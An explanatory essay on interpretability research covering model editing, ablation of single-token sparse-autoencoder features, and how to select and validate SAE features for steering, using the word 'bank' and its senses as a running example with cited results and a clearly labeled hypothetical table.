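Ait Hou and Hwa tried this kind of filter and scored how selectively each edit changed the intended sense. Edits filtered to favor sense-selective neurons scored 0.540, standard ROME edits 0.519, and edits using only sense-blind neurons 0.512. Filtering improved on standard edits by 0.021, or about 4%, which is statistically significant (*p* = 0.002) but small. Real neurons evidently don't divide as cleanly as those in the illustration. This supports the idea that shared word form makes edits affect other senses of the word, but a gain this small would rarely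 matter in practice.

Later work also found that standard tests overstate how well ROME works. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual tests with more realistic ones on three language models. On one set of questions, ROME's reliability fell from 0.85–0.99 to 0.56–0.69. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) used negated statements and fact-checking questions to show that leading editing methods often succeed through shortcuts instead of integrating the new fact into the model's knowledge. An edit could therefore look selective for one sense of "bank" only because the tests are too easy.

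### Removing single-token SAE features

For SAE features, the closest evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, who ablated single-token features without separating word senses. They chose features whose decoder directions pointed unusually closely toward one token's embedding. Wherever feature $i$ fired, they subtracted its contribution from the activation vector:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

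They then measured how much the logit for the feature's own token changed and compared this with the effect of removing other features of similar strength. Across seven model-SAE combinations, the token's logit fell significantly more than in the comparison group in 178 of 208 layers. Of the other 30 layers, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant fall | Median change in logit | Recovery |
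|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 95.5% |

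Most of the typical effects are tiny. A fall of 0.002 lowers the odds of the token by about 0.2%, while the fall of 0.374 in Llama-3.1-8B lowers them by about 31%. For a feature that fires on "bank", the measure records only how likely the model is to predict "bank" again as the next token, not whether the model can still use the word to understand the sentence.

Part of the effect probably comes from how Cho and colleagues chose the features. Removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding may lower the token's logit almost automatically, especially in models that use the same matrix for input and output. To check this, Cho and colleagues ablated other features whose directions were closest to the same embedding. Single-token features had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers, but the comparison features were often much less similar to the embedding. Even so, ablating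 the comparison features in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features.

### Early and late layers

In the Gemma models, ablating features in late layers changed the output more directly than ablating them in early layers. With Gemma Scope features in Gemma-2-2B, the logit fell by an average of 0.020 for ablations in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 for those in the last quarter. Early ablations disrupted the layers that followed more than late ablations did, by a factor of about 7 with Gemma Scope and 16 with BatchTopK.

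Part of that second result is inevitable, because in a model with 26 layers, an ablation in the first quarter has about 22 later layers to disrupt on average, while one in the last quarter has only two or three. The pattern for the output doesn't hold in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average fall was largest in layer 1, at 1.83, and stayed below 0.6 in each of the last eight layers.

### Moving a conclusion to another SAE

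Cho and colleagues conclude that Llama Scope features are largely replaceable and that Gemma Scope features usually are not. They base this partly on recovery, the share of features whose token keeps a similar rank in the same layer's logit lens output after the ablation. A token that falls from 100th to 190th place still counts as recovered, because its rank has less than doubled. They also found that ablations significantly disrupted later layers when made at only about a third of the layers with Llama Scope, but at 92–98% of them with Gemma Scope.

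Llama-3.1-8B has both the highest recovery and by far the largest median fall in the output logit, so "replaceable" is too strong a word for this model. A token whose logit is far above the others can lose much of it and keep its rank. Recovery means only that the rest of the activation vector still favors the token. It doesn't show that other features compensate for the ablation, because the model computes nothing between the ablation and the measurement.

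Cho and colleagues present the contrast as a difference between SAE families on the same base model, but their full-depth experiments used Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The base model could therefore explain much of the difference. SAE family also predicts the size of the effect poorly, since the median fall was over a hundred times larger in one Llama Scope model than in the other.

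Comparing Gemma Scope with BatchTopK is fairer because Cho and colleagues ran both on the same two Gemma models. They matched 627 pairs of features by token and layer. Removing BatchTopK features disrupted later layers more, but recovery was about the same. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the Gemma Scope feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the logit by 0.38, while removing the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating either feature in a pair disrupted roughly the same number of later layers for 93% of code and mathematics pairs, but only 29% of function-word pairs.

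Sparsity may explain some of these differences. In TopK SAEs for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the logit fell by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features per token, but by only 0.036 with 100. When more features are active, each one probably carries less of the signal for the word. JumpReLU SAEs did not show this trend.

A finding that a "bank" feature matters therefore partly reflects the SAE. Someone who switches to another SAE for the same model should find the corresponding feature and repeat the ablation, as Cho and colleagues recommend. For a question about word senses, it would also help to measure the effect on each sense separately, which they did not do.

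### Why ablation can't stand in for steering

Ait Hou and Hwa warn that steering with a sense-blind SAE feature could affect both senses of a word. This is a reasonable prediction, but they report no experiment that tests it. They ablated and edited neurons rather than SAE features.

Ablation tests what the model loses without a feature, while positive steering tests what the feature's direction can cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on the text tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a given context.

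In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found an extreme case in a toy model that had to store 32 artificial features in eight dimensions. The model stored some pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE learned one unit for each of these pairs. The unit fired for only one feature of the pair, so ablating it had no effect on the other. But steering it in the opposite direction strongly and specifically produced the other feature. A unit that has no effect on a feature when ablated can therefore still affect that feature when steered.

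Redundancy can cause a similar mismatch in real models. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found in a preliminary check that ablating a single SAE feature rarely changed behavior known to be tied to it, so the researchers steered features in both directions instead.

Removing a feature can also hurt a model's performance even when the feature gives no stable direction for steering. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed features from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in logits. In a task where the model had to learn arbitrary labels from examples, removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similar random features left it at 93.6%. None of the nine changed the output in one consistent direction.

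Features tied to facts about cities and countries rarely had consistent effects either. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 clearly had a single direction of effect. More than half fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues tested for, so the true number could be higher. They didn't examine word-form features. Repeating their analysis on a sense-blind "bank" feature would show whether removing it changes the output in the same way in sentences about loans and sentences about rivers.

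## Choosing and checking a feature before steering

Steering adds a feature's decoder direction to the activation vector whether or not the feature would have fired. Even if a feature fires only on "bank", steering with it usually adds the same vector at other tokens, such as "tomato" and "the". Its top-activating examples are therefore a poor guide to the effect of steering with it.

Researchers usually find features to steer with by looking at activations. *Qwen-Scope* describes two common methods. In the contrastive method, researchers collect texts with and without the property they want, then pick the features whose average activation differs most. In the other, they search the features' automatic labels. Either method could easily pick a feature that tracks a word's form rather than its meaning. "Bank" is much more common in financial text than elsewhere, so a feature for the word would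 stand out in the comparison, and its label might well be "banking and finance".

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested choosing features by statistical scores of this kind across several tasks and steering methods. The highest-scoring features were consistently not the best choice for steering.

### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues score what triggers a feature separately from what it does to the output. Both scores use $L$, the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder direction. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens, $T$, that are also in $L$:

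$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without the feature strongly amplified. In each run, they find the token in $L$ that the model ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

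The factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the output score is roughly the increase in the probability of the feature's most likely token. Computing the score takes one steered run per feature and no examples of the concept.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored highly on both.

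One layer-8 feature that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no clear effect. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering worked much better with a layer-22 feature that has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

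The "primary" example suggests how someone could mistake a word-form feature for a topic feature. If an early "bank" feature makes the model continue as if it had just read "bank", the next words might be "account" or "robbery". The output would seem to be about finance, although the feature supplied only the word "bank" and the model filled in the word's most common meaning.

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 prompts and counted how many tokens from $L$ appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features at random, rather than by score, made no significant difference. Some of this gain is expected because the score and the test are both based on the tokens in $L$. A feature that makes the model write "bank" would do well on both, whichever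 meaning the word has in the text.

### Testing more than one strength

A single steering run can also mislead. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, recommends varying the strength and comparing single features, sets of features and random directions. One of their features, in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, is labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples include phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They steered with it on eight questions about the model's identity and generated 96 answers at each strength.

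| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged as broken text | Word variety, relative to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 |

If the feature simply produced disclaimers, amplifying it shouldn't remove them. At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with contemplative language ("I ponder on the nature of thought"). But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, and none were at +1000. The disclaimers therefore fell to zero in text that was too repetitive to use.

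The standard detector missed most of this because it doesn't check for repeated phrases. It flags text that is under 20 characters long, has the same word six times in a row, or has 21 identical characters in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen caught these cases by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. They also found that perplexity under the unsteered model is a poor check, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a real change of style.

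A Gemma feature with a similar label gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share of answers written as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Word variety stayed at 0.98 of its usual level. The label described the model's usual behavior near this direction but did not predict the "we" voice.

### Combined features and random directions

Steering several features at once can cause damage that steering any one of them at the same strength does not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features together at −500, one related to philosophy, one to disclaimers and one to wonder. When asked for a tomato soup recipe, the model then sometimes wrote one filled with invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+" in place of a quantity. Suppressing any one of the three at −500 left recipes intact.

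This comparison isn't quite fair, because adding several directions changes the activation more than adding one. Adding $m$ perpendicular unit vectors, each at strength $c$, moves the activation by $c\sqrt{m}$, so three features move it about 1.7 times as far as one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also compared changes of about the same size.

| What they added | Outputs with invented codes |
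|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| One of the three, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

Both the direction and the size of the change clearly matter. It is less certain that combining features adds a separate kind of damage, because the confidence intervals for the three features and the single feature overlap. In a Llama model, one feature at matched strength also did nearly as much harm as three.

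Random directions also had an effect, reducing word variety in Qwen to 0.65 of its usual level. They are still a useful comparison, because if a random direction of the same length changes the output as much as the chosen feature does, the feature's meaning probably has little to do with the change.

### Features that follow a word or fragment

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give the clearest published examples of steering with word-bound features. In the Llama Scope SAEs they used for Llama-3.1-8B, a feature labeled "references to coffee" fires on the fragment "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed this feature on a prompt about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model stayed on the same topic but used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

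Another feature is labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it also fires on "exposure" in photography. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, a sentence about adjusting the "exposure" of an image became one about "the way a picture looks". The output still covered shutter speed and aperture. One would expect both results from steering with a feature tied to a word's form.

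They also compared five coffee-related features from one layer. For each feature, they chose ten words that closely matched its label, such as "WiFi" for café culture. Only two of the five word lists activated their own feature more than they activated the other four features. Choosing among these features by label would therefore be close to guessing, although the features did differ in how strongly they activated.

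Other features worked only at certain strengths. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favorite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. The soccer result may mean little, because almost any small change can alter which word a model samples, and Ronge and colleagues didn't test random directions for comparison. They present their cases as examples, so we can't tell how common such features are.

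Even if some features are tied to words, it can be hard to find one that makes a model use a given word. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, looked for features in Gemma-2-9B-it that became more active when the prompt included an instruction to use a particular word. The ten most active features were almost the same with and without the instruction, and Xie found no suitable feature.

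Xie concludes that no single SAE feature strongly encodes word inclusion. But the prompts ask for different words, so a feature for any one of them would hardly affect a ranking over the whole set. Xie also looked only at the last token of the prompt, where such a feature might not fire. The experiment didn't test whether steering with a "bank" feature would make the model write "bank".

### Prompting and simpler vectors

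Steering with even a well-chosen feature may work less well than prompting the model for what one wants. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares ways of making a model write about a given concept. A language model judge rates whether the text includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2. Arad and colleagues list the original AxBench results for Gemma-2-9B-it beside their own. Each of the two layers tested has its own set of concepts, so prompting also has two scores.

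| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, run by Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The simplest steering vector, difference of means, is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. SAE steering scored lower than this method in the original test and higher after filtering, but even then it scored only about half as high as prompting.

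Arad and colleagues report that their filter makes SAE steering two to three times as good, but they get this figure by comparing their filtered results with the original AxBench results. Compared with their own unfiltered results, steering is 1.9 times as good at layer 20 and 1.2 times as good at layer 31, so other differences in their setup must explain the rest of the gain. Filtering may also leave an easier set of concepts, because it removes any concept whose feature fails the filter.

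A later paper, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026), selects features by how much amplifying them changes the model's next-token probabilities. On three models, this improved steering by 52.5% over selecting by output score. The same gain on the best SAE score in the table would give about 0.83, still below prompting, though the two tests may not be comparable. The paper also found only a weak link between how interpretable SAEs are and how well they steer (a rank correlation of about 0.30), and this link disappeared among features chosen by the new method.

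This method has the same weakness as the output score. A feature that makes "bank" much more likely changes the next-token probabilities a lot, so it could rank highly even if it doesn't move the text toward finance.

Xie found that whether a difference vector or an SAE feature works better depends on the task. Without any instruction in the prompt, a difference vector made Gemma-2-9B-it write valid JSON 97.6% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best SAE feature. For uppercase text, the SAE feature worked 81.6% of the time and the difference vector 65.5%. That feature's label was about rules in user agreements, so searching the labels for "uppercase" would not have found it.

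In Xie's tests on a set of school math problems, steering Gemma-2-2B with a feature labeled "mathematical expressions and relationships" raised accuracy from 5.8% to 18.9%. Starting the answer with "Since" instead raised it to 18.4%. At high strength, steering produced "Since Since Since", so the feature may have helped mainly by supplying a good first word.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates steering methods based on earlier studies. It rates difference vectors as reliable and efficient. It finds mixed evidence on whether SAE-style steering is reliable, and lists its computing and data needs as drawbacks. Using a public SAE avoids most of the computing and data needed for training, but the researcher still has to find and test a feature.

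### An alternative built around senses

*Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) takes a different approach, called ACROS, which leaves a trained language model unchanged and adds a small network that gives each token a set of vectors for different aspects of its meaning. For "article", the words nearest to one vector include "published", while those nearest to another include "ruling" and "judiciary". ACROS weights the vectors by context and adds their sum to the model's final activation. In a 360-million-parameter model, this barely changed ordinary predictions.

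To test steering, Cruz and Aji increased one vector's contribution by 20% and checked whether the model gave more probability to substitutes that people had suggested for a word in its sentence. Probability rose in 89.8% of 5,161 cases when they chose the vector using only the model's own predictions, and in about half when they used a random vector.

On average, the total probability of the substitutes rose by only about 0.1% of its original value, for example from 10% to 10.01%. Cruz and Aji also compared the best ACROS vector with the best single coordinate of the model's ordinary activation. The coordinate had 6.2 times the effect but disturbed the model's overall predictions 31 times as much, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two distributions. They conclude that ACROS steers more precisely.

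That conclusion doesn't follow, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. An ACROS change 6.2 times as large would disturb the predictions about 39 times as much, slightly more than the ordinary coordinate did. The advantage of ACROS is that its vectors are easier to match to meanings. Cruz and Aji didn't compare ACROS with SAE steering or test whether strengthening one sense of a word leaves its other senses alone.

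### A procedure before steering

No published study tests every step from finding a word-form feature to measuring its effect on each sense of the word. Experiments support some steps of the procedure below, and the rest are only reasonable inferences.

1. Check whether the feature's examples share a word form in every activation range. This can identify a word-form feature, but using the result to predict steering is an inference.
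2. If they do, check whether the feature separates the word's senses. It is also an inference that a sense-blind feature will steer both senses, though the "exposure" example fits.
3. List the tokens that the decoder direction promotes and compute the output score. Experiments support the score as a way to drop features with little effect. Reading "Bank" and "banks" as signs of a word, and "loan" and "mortgage" as signs of a topic, is an inference.
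4. Steer at several strengths, both positive and negative, on prompts about the wanted sense, the other sense and neither. Experiments support varying the strength and measuring word variety. Dividing the prompts by sense is an inference.
5. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length, a difference vector and an ordinary prompt. Experiments support all three comparisons.
6. Decide whether to use the feature, combine it with others, replace it or reject it. The rules for this decision are mostly inference.

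In step 4, it makes sense to set the steering strength relative to the average length of the activation vectors. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found clean effects at 26% of that length in Gemma and 29% in Llama, while Qwen's text became repetitive at +32%. A sweep could run from 5% to about 30%, although other models and layers may have different limits.

For step 5, a difference vector can use the same word on both sides:

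$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{financial "bank"}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{river "bank"}}$$

Each $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average activation at "bank" in sentences with that sense. Subtracting the river average from the financial one should cancel most of what comes from the word itself and leave the difference in meaning. The vector will also point away from rivers, so a second version that compares financial text with ordinary text is worth testing.

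### Steering toward finance with a "bank" feature

Suppose a researcher wants a model to write about finance and finds a feature labeled "banking and finance". In every activation range, nearly all its peaks are on "bank", and it fires about equally on financial banks and riverbanks. Its output score is high. These results suggest that the feature tracks the word form and affects the output, but they don't show whether the effect is limited to that word.

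The researcher writes 50 financial prompts, 50 river prompts and 50 neutral prompts. A financial prompt might begin "The lender asked for", a river prompt "The canoe drifted toward the", and a neutral one "On Sundays, my family likes to". The researcher records whether each output contains "bank", then blanks out every "bank" before a judge decides whether the output is about finance, because the word alone could sway the judge.

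The table shows invented results at one positive strength. The last three columns are three different ways the test could turn out.

| Measure | No steering | Random direction | Inserts the word | Affects both senses | Shifts the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts: contains "bank" | 2% | 2% | 71% | 48% | 18% |
| Neutral prompts: about finance | 4% | 5% | 7% | 31% | 64% |
| River prompts: "bank" means riverside | 22% | 20% | 25% | 67% | 15% |
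| River prompts: about finance | 0% | 1% | 4% | 3% | 38% |
| Word variety, relative to unsteered | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

If steering only inserts the word "bank", that word becomes common but the rest of the text hardly changes. The low word variety suggests the model is also repeating itself.

A feature that affects both senses of "bank" is easier to misjudge. Steering with it seems to work fairly well on neutral prompts, because the model usually takes "bank" to mean a financial institution. On river prompts, it produces more mentions of riverbanks and almost none of finance. A researcher who tested only neutral prompts could easily keep the feature.

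If steering really shifts the topic to finance, the model writes about loans and savings even where "bank" doesn't appear. Its continuations of river prompts also move toward finance, perhaps with a story about paying for the canoe. This is expected when the finance direction is added to every token. Someone who wants river text to stay unchanged would have to steer only on selected prompts.

The financial prompts are used to test whether steering does damage. If the model already writes well about finance, steering shouldn't make that text repetitive or add needless uses of "bank".

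The topic-shifting feature is worth using if it works at least as well as the difference vector and an ordinary prompt. If its effect is clean but weak, the researcher could combine it with features for loans or deposits. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* gives some support for this. It found that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a classifier for the target behavior steered about equally well, and it suggests adding related features that the usual selection misses. The combined vector needs its own sweep, which should include unrelated tasks such as recipes.

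If a feature inserts the word or affects both senses, the researcher should replace it with a feature that also fires on "lender" and "mortgage", or with a difference vector. The researcher should reject any feature that does no better than random directions, or that makes the text repetitive before it changes the topic.

Using many different prompts matters more than generating many outputs from each. In the disclaimer experiment, the 87.5% figure had a confidence interval of about 79–93% when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treated all 96 answers as independent. The interval widened to 77–97% when they accounted for the answers coming from only eight prompts.

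### When the word is the target

A word-form feature is the right choice for controlling a word in all its senses. For example, an editor might want a model to stop using "exposure" but still discuss photography and chemical hazards. A feature for hazards would be a poor choice, because suppressing it could remove warnings about chemicals without removing the word.

The tests should then check that the word becomes rarer in all its senses while the topic stays the same. They should also include words that share a fragment, since suppressing "coff" to avoid "coffee" would affect "coffin" too. In the ablation experiments, removing a single-token feature usually changed its token's score very little, so a negative steering strength may be necessary.

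The obvious baseline is to lower the scores of the unwanted tokens directly, just before the model picks its next token. This requires no SAE and has a predictable effect on those tokens. Steering with a feature is worth the trouble only if it does something better, such as leading the model to plan a natural sentence without the word.
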